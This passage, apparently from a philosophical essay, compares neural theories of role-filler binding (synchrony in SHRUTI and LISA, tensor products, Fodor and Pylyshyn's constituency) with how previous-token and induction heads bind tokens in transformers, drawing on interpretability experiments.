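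Synchrony avoids the conflict because John activates the same units in both roles. But Hummel and Holyoak estimate that only four to six groups of units can be active and out of step with one another.

LISA can also represent only one level of structure at a time. In "Sam believes that John loves Mary", John and Mary must fire at different moments, but "John loves Mary" as a whole must fire at the same moment as the role *what is believed*. LISA therefore processes "Sam believes something" and "John loves Mary" in turn. SHRUTI can put several roles in one phase because each role has its own unit, whereas in LISA the roles' patterns would blend.

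### Does the brain use timing in this way?

Much of the evidence for synchrony comes from vision. In 1989, Gray and Singer reported that cells in the visual cortex of cats fired in rhythm with the activity around them when a bar of light moved across the visual field. Shastri and Ajjanagadde suggested that the brain might use this rhythm to mark cells that respond to the same object, though they did not claim that the brain stores rules and facts as SHRUTI does.

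Binding by synchrony would require each visual neuron to carry two distinct signals, a difficulty that Shadlen and Movshon (1999) describe in their critical review, *Synchrony Unbound*. One signal shows how well the stimulus suits the neuron, and the other marks the neuron as a member of a group. Hummel and Holyoak argue that this separation is essential, because a unit's activity already carries other information and a binding tag must be independent of it. But the cells receiving these signals must then read strength and timing separately, which is easier to build into a model than to demonstrate in a brain.

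Another difficulty is that early experiments focused on pairs of neurons that respond to overlapping or aligned parts of the visual field. Such neurons may share many inputs, which could make them fire together whether or not they help bind anything. *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping?* (2005) reports a test that used partly hidden objects and a wider range of neurons in area MT, a part of the visual cortex that responds to motion. The neurons' synchrony depended little on whether the features belonged together.

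Defenders of synchrony sometimes make only a modest claim. *Does Time Help to Understand Consciousness?* (1999), a reply to several commentaries, notes wide agreement that timing may be a plausible solution to at least some binding problems. It predates the MT experiment. A mechanism that is plausible for some binding problems may still play no part in binding roles such as giver and recipient.

Hummel and Holyoak offer a better defence. They claim that representing structure requires some tag that is independent of activation, and that any realistic tag will have a limited number of values, but they are not committed to synchrony as the tag. Negative results from visual cortex therefore count against timing as the tag, but not against the more general claim. The general claim also lets us compare these models with transformers, which have no firing times but might use something else as a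 tag.

### A shared moment and a shared position

A position in a transformer is the closest thing to a phase. In SHRUTI, everything that fires in Mary's phase is about Mary, and the same links operate in every phase. Similarly, the residual stream at each position in a transformer collects information about the token there, and the same weights operate at every position. A previous-token head therefore adds its copy of A to the residual stream at B's position, which already contains B.

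| | Binding by synchrony | Previous-token write |
|---|---|---|
| What marks two items as bound | They fire at the same moment | They are in the vector at the same position |
| How long the binding lasts | As long as the units keep firing in step | For the rest of the text |
| How many it can hold | About 5 to 10 entities in SHRUTI, 4 to 6 groups in LISA | One for every position after the first |
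| How it passes through a rule | One role's unit passes its phase to another's | A later head matches the copy and retrieves the token beside it |
| What happens to the filler's code | It stays the same | The original stays the same, but the copy changes |

Position satisfies Hummel and Holyoak's requirement for a tag, because any vector can occur at any position. But a shared position shows only that A and B belong together, not which came first. The OV matrix marks the order by changing A's pattern. In the hand-built induction circuit, the codes for A as the current token and A as the previous token don't overlap at all. Hummel and Holyoak objected to this loss of similarity in combined codes. The write therefore resembles synchrony in how it pairs the tokens, but a tensor product in how it marks the role.

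In SHRUTI, each role has its own unit that fires in the filler's phase, so the filler doesn't have to change. Whether a changed copy still counts as the same filler depends on what role-filler independence requires.

The write is also much more durable. In a left-to-right model, later tokens can't change the vectors at earlier positions, so a write stays unchanged until the text ends. Synchronous bindings need continuous activity, and in the recordings Shastri used, synchrony lasted several hundred milliseconds. Hummel and Holyoak therefore assign long-term storage to dedicated units. They note that people with severe amnesia for new events can still reason, as one would expect if the brain has separate mechanisms for temporary and permanent bindings. The previous-token write is temporary too, but it can remain available for thousands of tokens.

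GPT-2 small has 1,024 positions, so one head can make up to 1,023 of these bindings. The head needs no extra weights for them, whereas SHRUTI needs another set of units for each additional instance of a relation. The number of positions is finite, as Hummel and Holyoak's general claim predicts, but it is about a hundred times SHRUTI's upper limit. It may still be hard for a later head to retrieve one binding among so many.

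The two schemes also handle variables differently. SHRUTI's link from *recipient* to *owner* passes on only the timing of Mary's pulses, so it needs no other information about her. An induction head has to recognise the transformed copy of A, so a transformer may learn induction for just a few trigger tokens, while a rule in SHRUTI automatically applies to every entity that can have a phase.

A transformer could also apply a rule in roughly SHRUTI's way. If the vector at "Mary" already encoded that she is the recipient, an MLP could add "owner" at the same position without moving her name. A previous-token head instead copies the filler to a new position.

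Attention has more in common with von der Malsburg's original proposal than with SHRUTI. In his theory, the correlation between two cells' signals controls whether the connection between them conducts. In attention, the match between a query and a key controls how much information passes between two positions. This is clearer in an induction head, whose connections depend on which tokens match, than in a previous-token head, which makes nearly the same connections in every text.

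### Do rotary angles work like phases?

Rotary position encoding may seem to provide the missing phase, because it rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on position, and a phase is also an angle, measured around a cycle of activity. It is even more like a network by Mozer and colleagues, which Hummel and Holyoak mention as an alternative to synchrony and which uses imaginary numbers as binding tags. A complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part, can be drawn as an arrow whose length represents activation and whose angle represents the tag.

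In both SHRUTI and rotary attention, only differences between angles matter. Shifting every phase by the same amount leaves SHRUTI's bindings unchanged, just as shifting every position by the same amount leaves rotary attention scores unchanged.

In binding by synchrony, units that share a phase form a group, so if *recipient* and *owner* each fire with Mary, they also fire with each other. A rotary angle doesn't mark a pair as bound in this way, and tokens at neighbouring positions never have the same rotation. In a previous-token head, the query at position 5 lines up with the key at position 4, and the query at position 6 lines up with the key at position 5. If lining up meant being bound, this chain would join every token into one group. That doesn't happen because queries and keys serve different functions.

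Unrelated tokens can have almost the same rotation, as tokens 44 positions apart do in the fastest pair of dimensions. In a synchrony network, a match like this would bind the two items, but in a previous-token head it is only a source of error. SHRUTI's phases also represent who did what, whereas the rotation angles depend only on position and would be the same if the sentence had different words or if different people had given and received the book.

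The angle also isn't part of what the head writes. Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys but not the values the head copies, so the rotation affects only how much of each token's information arrives. GPT-2 small has no rotary encoding, yet its previous-token heads make the same kind of write.

An angle could work like a shared phase only if the model put it into the vectors of both items and a later component detected the match. Language models do use shared tags of this general kind, called binding IDs, for items that may be far apart in the text.

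## Does a token stay the same symbol when its role changes?

In SHRUTI, the same unit represents Mary whether she is receiving a book or owning one. In a transformer, a token A is represented by the vector u(A) at its own position and by a different vector, OV · u(A), at the next position. Whether the second vector still counts as A matters for two requirements that defenders of symbolic theories of mind have set for neural networks. *Constituency* requires a complex symbol to contain its parts, and *role-filler independence* requires an item to remain the same item in every role.

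### Symbols that contain their parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn explain constituency by comparing two machines that infer A from "A and B". One is a network in which a node for "A and B" excites a node for A. The other writes P on its tape whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears there. On the tape, the expression "A and B" literally contains the expression "A". In the network, the node for "A and B" excites the node for A but does not contain it. The same rule lets the tape machine infer C from "C and D", while the network would need another pair of connected nodes.

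They call a system *classical* if it builds complex representations out of meaningful parts and its processes respond to how those parts are arranged. Their main argument for such systems is that thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry", which is easy to explain if both thoughts have the same parts. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, summarise the resulting dilemma. Either neural networks fail to capture the systematic character of thought, or they capture it by implementing a classical system and so offer no alternative to one.

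Smolensky presented tensor products as a solution. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991; first published 1990) replied that his solution does not work. They stipulated that one expression is a classical constituent of another "only if the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened". To token a symbol is to produce an instance of it, as the machine does when it writes "A" on its tape. A tensor product contains no instance of the two vectors used to form it. They therefore argued that it can represent a structure without having one.

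According to Aydede's *Language of Thought* (1997), their deeper worry was that if the parts are absent, they can't cause anything, so no process can respond to them. Fodor returned to this point in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997). Smolensky had said that the structure encoded in his vectors explains the facts about thought "acausally", and Fodor compared this to the offer of a free lunch.

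### Parts that can be recovered

The philosopher van Gelder (1989) answered in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes* that a complex representation need not contain its parts, as long as procedures can reliably build it from them and recover them from it. He called this *functional* compositionality. In *concatenative* compositionality, the kind found in written formulas, the whole preserves an instance of each part.

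His example uses Gödel numbers, a way of coding logical formulas as whole numbers. If "not" has the number 3 and the sentence P has the number 5, then "not P" has the number

2³ × 3⁵ = 1944.

Factorising 1944 as 2³ × 3⁵ recovers the exponents 3 and 5 in the right order, even though the numeral "1944" doesn't contain a 5. Van Gelder wrote that "representations of structure need not be structured representations". He took classical theorists to be committed to concatenation, so a network with functional compositionality could escape the dilemma by being systematic without being classical.

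Aydede rejects the premise, shared by both sides, that a language of thought requires concatenation. The two properties by which Fodor and Pylyshyn define classical systems don't specify how a system physically stores the parts, so he regards concatenation as an implementation detail. On his view, a network with both properties would have a language of thought even if its parts were only recoverable. He leaves open whether recoverable parts can support processes that respond to structure, and points out that Fodor and McLaughlin assumed without argument that they can't.

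The previous-token write adds vectors instead of multiplying them, and sums seem closer than products to containing their parts.

### Is A part of the vector at B?

After a sharp previous-token head has acted, the residual stream at B is u(B) + OV · u(A). That expression has a term for each token, but a sum doesn't always contain its terms in any useful sense. The number 7 is 5 + 2, but it is also 4 + 3. Similarly, for any vector z, the stream at B is equal to

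(u(B) + z) + (OV · u(A) − z)

and nothing in the total favours one way of dividing it over another.

A token would stay the same symbol if the model stored each role in a separate subspace and used the same code for the token in each. In the hand-built induction circuit, the vector at position 2 is (0, 1, 0) followed by (1, 0, 0), and the second block is exactly the code for A. The two codes are literally concatenated, like letters on a tape. A rotated version of the circuit, with both codes spread over all six coordinates, would behave identically, so it would be odd to call one version classical and the other not. Fodor and Pylyshyn seem to allow for this, since they require only that the same physical relation, or a "functionally equivalent" one, encode a given structural relation in every expression.

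In a trained model, the two subspaces may overlap. The less they overlap, the stronger the case that the vector at B contains the copy. But the classical definition doesn't allow for degrees, so a Fodorian could insist on perfect separation. That would be a strict standard, since written symbols can still be readable when the ink smudges.

Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the parts of a pattern spread over many units are constituents only if they have meanings of their own. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, give three conditions that philosophers commonly set for saying that a pattern of activity represents something: it must carry information about that thing, influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be able to misrepresent.

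The copy meets the first two conditions, because it carries information about the previous token and induction heads use it. The "ninja turtle pirate" test suggests that it also meets the third, because the vector at "pirate" falsely encoded "ninja" as the previous token and the model's prediction followed the error. Calling this an error assumes that the copy's function is to record the previous token. Accurate copies improved prediction, so training preserved the head's behaviour, which could give the copy that function.

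The copy also answers Fodor and McLaughlin's worry about causes, at least for attention scores, because the structure explains these scores by helping to cause them. If we ignore the rescaling of vectors, the score that an induction head gives to position B is the sum of the scores it would give to u(B) alone and to OV · u(A) alone. Replacing the copy of A with a copy of C therefore changes the total by a predictable amount.

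Another instance of A remains at A's own position, because the previous-token head adds to the stream at B without changing the stream at A. So if the complex symbol is the whole text, it contains A. But an induction head finds B by matching the copy of A stored at B, not the original. In the "ninja" test, "turtle" was still just before "pirate", yet the prediction followed the copy.

| Fact | Constituency | Role-filler independence |
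|---|---|---|
| The original A stays at its own position | A is present, but the induction head doesn't use it to find B | The token's usual code survives binding |
| The induction head responds to the copy | The copy does causal work | The model treats two different codes as matching |
| One matrix makes the copy of every token | The same relation joins the parts in every pair | The role is the same whatever fills it |

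The original is undoubtedly an instance of A, but the copy has the causal effect. A classical constituent must both be an instance of its symbol and have that effect, so the case for constituency depends on whether the copy is also an instance of A.

### Two shapes of one letter

A capital A and a small a have different shapes, but readers treat them as the same letter. In Aydede's account of notation, every type of symbol needs a criterion for which physical marks belong to it, and that criterion can be a list of very different alternatives. The only restriction is that no mark may belong to two types.

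By this standard, u(A) and OV · u(A) can both be instances of A, as long as OV · u(A) doesn't equal u(B) for some other token B. A permutation can break this rule by mapping u(A) to u(B).

Aydede also sets conditions for any operation that builds complex symbols. The operation's output must differ from its input, different inputs must give different outputs, and some procedure must be able to recover both the input and the operation. A previous-token head meets these conditions if it copies every token distinctly into a separate subspace. Gemma's apostrophe head does not meet them, because it gives the same output for every previous token except an apostrophe.

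However, a list of alternatives is easy to make up. We could just as well declare that u(A) and the copy of an unrelated token C are two shapes of one symbol. Pairing each token with its own copy is less arbitrary because the model pairs them, as the induction head's scores show. Similarly, capital and small letters are the same letter only because readers and writers use them that way.

### What carries over from one role to another

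Role-filler independence is central to Hummel and his colleagues' argument against conjunctive codes, such as separate units for "John as lover" and "John as beloved". A system with such a code has to learn everything about John twice, once for each role. *The Best Game in Town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2023) lists role-filler independence and discrete constituents among six properties that typically go together in a language of thought.

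The previous-token head applies the same OV matrix to every token, so "previous" is the same role whatever fills it. It is less clear whether the filler stays the same, because u(A) and OV · u(A) are different vectors. In the hand-built circuit, they are perpendicular if we compare all six coordinates, but identical if we compare only the contents of the two blocks. Simply comparing the codes therefore doesn't settle whether A remains the same symbol.

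It is more informative to ask what a model could carry over from one role to the other. Suppose that a later component detects plural nouns by multiplying the stream by a vector w, so that w · u(A) is large when A is plural. To detect a plural noun in the role "previous", the component needs another vector, w′, such that

w′ · OV · u(A) = w · u(A)

for every token A. In the hand-built circuit, the vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) detects A as the current token but gives zero for A as the previous token. Detecting A in that role takes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). What a component has learned about current tokens therefore doesn't carry over to previous tokens automatically.

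But once the component has learned w′ from some nouns, w′ will also work for others, provided that OV copied the information about number, because the same matrix made all the copies. The previous-token write thus allows transfer between fillers but not, without further learning, between roles. This puts it between the two schemes that Hummel and Holyoak compared. Unrelated conjunctive units allow neither kind of transfer, while LISA, which uses the same units for John in every role, allows both.

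The write satisfies role-filler independence if that means fillers and roles vary independently and combine in a uniform way, but not if it means a filler must have the same code in both roles. Hummel and his colleagues require the same code, since they object to any code in which binding changes how a system represents the filler. It isn't obvious that systematic behaviour requires identical codes.

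Some behavioural evidence comes from artificial datasets in which a word appears in only one role during training, such as subject, and in a different role, such as object, during testing. Millière and Buckner report in their 2026 survey that standard transformers are nearly perfect at this. The same models failed almost completely when the structure was new, for example when a prepositional phrase modified a subject after modifying only objects in training. Researchers later traced some of these failures to accidental features of the datasets, such as a correlation between a structure and its place in the sequence, and models improved significantly once those features were removed.

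These tests don't isolate previous-token heads, and role-filler independence is in any case a claim about what happens inside a system. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) says that research on systematicity gradually shifted from representations to behaviour, and argues for distinguishing the two. A model could use any of several kinds of internal representation to put words into new roles correctly.

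### What a Fodorian can still deny

Millière and Buckner (2024) conclude that the subspace where the head stores the previous token works "rather like a variable in a classical symbolic program" because it can hold any token. They compare the circuit to *indirect addressing*, in which a program uses a stored address to find a value, and argue that the circuit separates storage from use, as computing with variables requires.

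A Fodorian could accept this account of how the information is stored but question how it is read. The tape machine's rule applies to anything of the form "P and Q". An induction head might instead have a long list of associations, each linking one token's vector to its copy. That would resemble Fodor and Pylyshyn's network of nodes, which needs a separate connection for every case.

A list of this kind is unlikely in a large model because the induction head's matrix can't contain 50,000 unrelated entries. The copies made by a 64-dimensional head lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions, so if 64 of them are linearly independent, every other copy is a weighted sum of those 64. If the matrix correctly turns those 64 back into the original vectors, apart from whatever OV discarded, it must do the same for every other token in the vocabulary, because it is linear.

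Real induction heads have more freedom because they need only approximate matches, and a small model can have more dimensions than tokens. A list is then possible. The models that Bietti and colleagues trained on fixed trigger tokens learned to apply induction only to those tokens.

That result supports another of Fodor and McLaughlin's objections. They held that human thought is systematic as a matter of law, so a theory of its architecture should explain why it could hardly be otherwise, not just show that a network *can* be systematic. The copying half of the circuit meets this standard, since an attention head must apply its single OV matrix to every token. The matching half doesn't, because it depends on the training data. A Fodorian can therefore say that induction is systematic in today's language models because of their training data, not because they are transformers.

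This point seems to deserve a limited concession. It counts against transformers as an explanation of why human thought is systematic, which was Fodor and McLaughlin's subject, but not against the claim that a particular trained model binds fillers to roles.

Millière and Buckner conclude in their 2026 survey that transformers can learn systematic computations over vectors with a hidden compositional structure. They write that it is still debated whether this amounts to implementing a classical architecture.

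### Normalisation and MLP layers

So far, one matrix has related every token to its copy. Two other parts of a transformer complicate this.

Most models rescale each vector to a standard length before a head reads it. This hardly affects the previous-token head, because rescaling u(A) changes the copy's length but not its direction. It affects the induction head more, because that head reads a vector that also contains the current token. Suppose the copy has length 3 and is perpendicular to the current token's vector. If the current token's vector has length 4, their sum has length 5, so the copy is 0.60 times as long as the sum. If the current token's vector has length 1.25, the sum has length 3.25, and the copy is 0.92 times as long.

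The difference can be large after softmax. If a copy with a share of 1 would score 12, these two would score 7.2 and 11.1. In a context of 1,000 tokens where every other position scores zero, the first would get 57 per cent of the attention and the second 98 per cent. The same filler in the same role keeps its identity, because the copy still points in the same direction, but the token that follows it can make it harder to retrieve by weakening the copy.

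MLP layers can change the filler before a later head copies it. For example, the vector at "bank" may differ between "river bank" and "savings bank" by the time L4H11 reads it, and the head would copy that difference.

After the head has acted, an MLP can also respond to the two tokens together. Let a be 1 if the previous token is "New" and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if the current token is "York" and 0 otherwise. A unit that computes

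max(0, a + b − 1)

is active only when both are present. This is a conjunctive code of the kind Hummel and his colleagues criticised, and no matrix applied to "New" alone could produce it. But the MLP adds its output to the stream, and the separate copy of "New" remains there unless some later component cancels it. A model can therefore keep a fused code and a separable one in the same vector.

### Tokens and words

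Fused codes are useful because many tokens are only fragments. "Waxwing", the name of a bird, may be split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". At "wing", a previous-token head records "ax", which here is only a piece of the bird's name. The fillers of this role are pieces of text, while those in Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples are usually thoughts or concepts.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that language models also have induction heads that copy whole words. To identify these heads, they gave four models with about seven or eight billion parameters a series of random tokens followed by a multi-token name, and then repeated the text. They took each head's output from just before the name was due to reappear and inserted it into a run in which the first half of the text was different. A head that copies single tokens should raise the probability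 of only the name's first token. Some heads also raised the probability of the second token, which suggests that they carried the whole name. When random tokens replaced the name, the largest such effect was at least three times smaller.

Feucht and colleagues call these *concept induction heads*, and call the ordinary kind *token induction heads*. Mostly different heads scored highest on the two measures. If a text contains "the windowpane" and then "the" again, a token head attends from the second "the" to "window", the token that followed the first "the", while a concept head attends to "ane", the last piece of the word, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word.

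The previous-token write can't explain how a concept head finds "ane", because at that position it records "p", the middle piece of "windowpane", and nothing about "the". Concept heads need information about the preceding *word*, or some other way to find the right position.

To see what each kind of head contributes, Feucht and colleagues gave the models lists of ten words followed by a second list to complete. The second list contained the same words, their translations, their synonyms or their antonyms. In another version, both lists consisted of random tokens. They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with their averages. In Llama-2-7b, the results were as follows:

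| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translations, synonyms and antonyms | Largely unaffected | Accuracy drops |

Results were similar in Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b, but removing token heads had a less clear effect in Pythia-6.9b. The difference between the two kinds of head was also smaller for single-token words.

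When Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads from Llama-2-7b and asked it to copy a sentence, it paraphrased, keeping most of the meaning but changing the word order and leaving out a phrase. When given a short Python loop, Llama-3-8b wrote a one-line expression that does the same thing.

Verbatim copying therefore depends on heads that track the exact form of each token. This fits Fodor and Pylyshyn's account of a classical machine, which responds to the form of its symbols and can behave differently if someone swaps one for a synonym. The concept heads respond to something more abstract. Feucht and colleagues took the output of the top 80 concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish into Italian and inserted it into one that translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. Llama-2-7b then tended to produce the Chinese word for "child".

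The output of another group, called function vector heads, had the opposite effect, changing the language of the answer but not its meaning. The model can thus vary an answer's meaning and language separately, and the same code for "child" works with either language. Hummel and his colleagues wanted this kind of constancy from a filler, although an output language is not a role in the way that "agent" or "previous token" is.

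## What happens with repeated tokens, many bindings and nested structure?

Most examples so far have involved one pair of tokens at a time. A real sentence needs many bindings at once, may contain the same word twice, and has some phrases nested inside others. In *Foundations of Language* (2002), the linguist Ray Jackendoff used these facts to pose four challenges for theories of how the brain handles language: how neurons make the huge number of bindings in a sentence, how they keep two instances of one word apart, how they apply a rule to any value of a variable, and how they hold the same structure in both working memory and long-term memory.

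Gayler (2003) replied in *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience* that schemes that compress each binding into a fixed-length vector can meet all four challenges. In *Neural blackboard architectures of combinatorial structures in cognition*, van der Velde and de Kamps (2006) instead proposed a "blackboard". The neurons that represent a word stay where they are, and temporary connections join them to the neurons for other words, preserving the structure of the sentence.

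### How many bindings at once?

Jackendoff's main example is the sentence "The little star's beside a big star". His analysis covers its sounds, grammar, meaning and spatial layout, and Gayler counted about 130 elements and 160 relations in it. Examples from vision, such as a red square beside a blue circle, need only a few bindings.

The combinations are also usually new. Van der Velde and de Kamps note that an average English-speaking 17-year-old knows more than 60,000 words, enough for at least 10²⁰ sentences of up to 20 words. A brain can't have a neuron for each sentence. It has to make the bindings in the time it takes to understand the sentence, which is too short for extensive training.

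A previous-token head can bind new combinations of tokens quickly, because it works on every position in parallel and doesn't need to change its weights. If each word is one token, the head makes seven bindings in "the little star is beside a big star". It can make hundreds more in a longer text, while SHRUTI can keep track of only about five to ten entities.

But all seven bindings have the same role. Most of Jackendoff's 160 relations are of other kinds, so a model needs many heads that record different relations, and these heads must share the space at each position. If twelve heads each had their own 64-dimensional subspace, they would fill a 768-dimensional stream and leave no room for the current token.

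Even for word order alone, a position may need to hold more than one preceding token. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple construction in which one head copies the token one step back, another copies the token two steps back, and so on up to k steps. Each head writes to its own block of coordinates, so the construction needs k heads and k extra blocks.

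*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) describes a more compact code, in which a single head stores several tokens by giving them different amounts of attention. The weights are in proportion to powers of three, with the smallest on the newest token. Suppose the last three tokens are A B A. The newest A has a weight of 1, B has 3 and the oldest A has 9, out of a total of 13. The head writes

(10/13) · A + (3/13) · B

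and the order is recoverable because 10 can only be 9 + 1. A plain average would give two thirds A and one third B for any order of the three tokens.

This is a tensor product in which each role is a single number. Smolensky's exact unbinding doesn't work here because single numbers can't be linearly independent, so no matrix could extract the middle token. An induction head can still find an earlier place with the same context without extracting that token, because it only has to check whether two of these vectors point in the same direction.

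The code requires high numerical precision. With ten tokens, the newest gets 1/29,524 of the attention, and each parameter needs more bits as the number of tokens grows. The construction proves that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. The small models that D'Angelo and colleagues trained used a separate head for each distance.

### Two stars

The word "star" occurs twice in Jackendoff's sentence. If both occurrences activate the same neurons, and these are linked to both "little" and "big", the network represents a single star that is both little and big. Van der Velde and de Kamps consider giving the word several sets of neurons, but object that it would then no longer have a single meaning. If "cat" in "cat chases mouse" and "cat" in "dog bites cat" had different neurons, the two facts would be about different kinds of animal.

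Vector codes have a similar problem. As Gayler points out, adding the vector for "star" to itself gives the same vector at twice the length, which doesn't represent two stars. Binding each star to its property helps only in some cases. If * stands for binding, then

little * star + red * star = (little + red) * star

so a little star and a red star have the same code as one little red star. Gayler's solution is to give each object an identity tag, which he computes by permuting the vector for the object's own properties. Two objects with exactly the same properties still get the same code, and he finds this reasonable.

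In a transformer, position does the work of the tag. After a previous-token head has acted, the streams at the two stars are

u(star) + OV · u(little) and u(star) + OV · u(big).

Gallant and Okaywe aim to keep the two stars distinct but partly similar, since both are stars. These vectors do so, because the cosine between the two sums is 0.5 if the four terms have equal length and the different ones are perpendicular. In Gayler's scheme, "little * star" and "big * star" have no similarity.

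Position also separates objects with identical properties. If the text mentions a little star twice, the two streams may be nearly the same in an early layer, but they are still two entries that a later head can attend to.

The objection about two kinds of cat doesn't apply either, because every occurrence of "cat" starts from the same embedding and the same weights process it at every position. Whatever the model has learned about cats therefore applies to each copy. A neural blackboard rules out copying. In *Combinatorial structures and processing in Neural Blackboard Architectures* (2015), van der Velde and de Kamps hold that the brain's representations of concepts stay in place and cannot be copied or transported. If they are right, a previous-token head is a poor model of how the brain binds words, even if it binds them successfully in a transformer.

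### When one role has two fillers

A later head may be unable to choose between two instances even when they are stored separately. For example, suppose the task is to predict the token after A B A C A. The hand-built induction head gives a score of 8 to every position whose previous token matches the current one, so the positions of B and C both score 8.

| Position | Token | Previous token | Score from position 5 | Attention weight |
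|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | B | A | 8 | 0.4997 |
| 3 | A | B | 0 | 0.0002 |
| 4 | C | A | 8 | 0.4997 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.0002 |

The head predicts B and C with almost equal probability. A higher score doesn't break the tie, because it raises both positions equally.

The bindings are intact. The role "comes right after A" has two fillers in this text, and the head returns both. If the text were A B A B A C A, three positions would match and B would get two thirds of the weight. This is sensible for predicting the next token, since the weights reflect how often each token has followed A. It is less useful if another head uses the result for a further lookup, because a vector that is half B and half C doesn't identify either token.

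A head can break the tie by favouring recent matches. One construction by Yang and colleagues subtracts 1/(j + 1) from the score at position j, so later positions score slightly higher. If the head multiplies the adjusted scores by 8, C gets 74 per cent of the attention and B gets 26 per cent. The method becomes impractical in long texts because the adjustments at positions 1,000 and 1,002 differ by only two millionths.

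A head can also match more than one previous token. *What One Cannot, Two Can* defines a **kth-order induction head** as one whose attention is highest exactly where the preceding k tokens match the last k tokens of the text. In the text "red apple pie green apple tart red apple", an ordinary induction head at the last "apple" would split its attention between "pie" and "tart", because both follow "apple". A second-order head would attend most to "pie", the only word that follows "red apple".

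In the construction by D'Angelo and colleagues, each matching token adds to the score. If every match adds 8, "pie" scores 16 and "tart" scores 8, so softmax gives "pie" 99.97 per cent of the attention. Adding scores multiplies weights, so two separate comparisons can work almost like a single test for "red apple".

In this construction, the second head's QK matrix is S ⊗ I. The small matrix S acts only on roles. It makes the head compare the current token at one position with the token one step back at the other, and the token one step back at the first position with the token two steps back at the second. The identity matrix I acts only on fillers and makes each token match only itself, so the comparison is the same for every token.

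With smaller scores, the head also uses partial matches. If each match adds 2 instead of 8, "pie" gets 80 per cent, "tart" gets 11 and the other six positions share the rest. This can help, because long contexts rarely repeat exactly. Older statistical language models dealt with the same problem by mixing predictions from long and short contexts, which is called *smoothing*. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that their circuit computes such a mixture. It relies on long matches when the text contains them and on shorter ones otherwise.

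They tested this on second-order *Markov chains* with a vocabulary of five tokens, in which the last two tokens determined the probabilities for the next one. Each sequence had new probabilities, which the model had to infer from the text. In one version, contexts that ended in the same token tended to have similar continuations, so partial matches were informative. A standard two-layer transformer learned the predicted circuit. Its first-layer heads copied the tokens one and two steps back, and its second layer attended to both full and partial matches. A hand-built version with two trainable numbers predicted about as well as the fully trained models.

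In the trained models without MLPs, whose weights are easier to read, a match on the most recent token counted more than a match on the older one. This suits the data, because contexts that shared their most recent token were the ones with related continuations.

In another version, each context's next-token probabilities were unrelated to those of other contexts, so partial matches did not help predict the next token. When these sequences began with a special start marker, the second-layer head attended to exact matches and gave a fixed share of its attention to the marker. This has an effect like adding a small constant to every token's count, so tokens that have not yet appeared in the context still get some probability. The training data thus determined whether the head required both words of "red apple" to match or counted each word as separate evidence.

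Matching on more tokens helps only if the longer context fits some earlier occurrences of the current token and not others. In A B A C A, the final A follows C, while the first A follows nothing and the second follows B. Neither earlier A matches on two tokens, so B and C remain tied as predictions for the next token.

### Does the rule apply to every token?

Jackendoff's challenge about variables draws heavily on *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), in which the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the most common type of neural network could not manipulate symbols. Van der Velde and de Kamps explain Marcus's analysis as follows: people work out relations between particular things using abstract rules over variables, such as the rule that recipients own what they receive, and a list of known cases would not be enough to do this.

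In the induction circuit, copying meets this requirement automatically, but matching depends on training. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat and colleagues analyse what kind of training makes matching general. They observe that the induction rule still holds when the vocabulary is consistently relabelled, so the mechanism that completes "a b … a" with b should also complete "u v … u" with v. They prove that if the training data and the model's initial weights both treat tokens as interchangeable in this way, gradient descent on average preserves this property in the weights. The proof covers a simplified transformer with fixed OV matrices and allows for tokens that have fixed partners.

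In one experiment, they repeatedly replaced the vectors for 64 rare tokens with new random ones during training, so the model could not memorise them. Each test text contained four pairs of rare tokens, followed by the first token of one pair. The model completed the pair correctly 77 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among the four candidates. It still scored 75 per cent when they removed everything from its trained weights except three components, which attended to the previous token, matched tokens and produced the answer. Removing any one of those three as well reduced accuracy to 5 per cent or less.

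This is good evidence that a transformer can apply the rule to arbitrary values. However, copying and matching are about the simplest operations on a variable. The rule about recipients and owners relates several roles, and the previous-token write provides only one. Gayler also notes that variables in grammar usually have types, so a noun slot accepts only nouns. The role "previous token" accepts any token.

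### What stays after the text is gone?

Theories of the brain usually place working memory in the activity of neurons and long-term memory in the connections between them. In his challenge about memory, Jackendoff argued that language needs the same structures in both, and that the two versions should work in the same way.

Gayler attributes the difficulty to working memory and long-term memory having different forms. In a typical neural network, an item in working memory is a vector of activations and long-term memory is a matrix of connections, so the two differ in size and can't be compared directly. To solve this, he uses vectors of the same length for both.

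Transformers have the difficulty Gayler describes, because the binding for "little star" is a vector that lasts only as long as the text. The weights hold the rule for making such bindings.

Weights can also store particular pairs, but as direct mappings from one token to the next. Musat and colleagues give the example of "Alan", which "Turing" often follows in computer science books. A model can learn to predict "Turing" from "Alan" without a previous-token head or an earlier mention of the name. If a text is about the mathematician Alan Baker, the model has to use the context instead.

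The two kinds of memory compete during training. In the experiments by Musat and colleagues, the direct mapping developed first, and it then slowed the growth of the induction circuit because it had already solved many of the examples. They prove that the circuit's gradient, the signal that drives its learning, shrinks to about

f_r + (1 − f_r) · f_v

of its original size. Here f_r is the proportion of rare tokens, and f_v is how often a common token has a successor other than its usual one. If both are 10 per cent, the gradient falls to 19 per cent. Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears three times among many unrelated ones, the gradient roughly triples.

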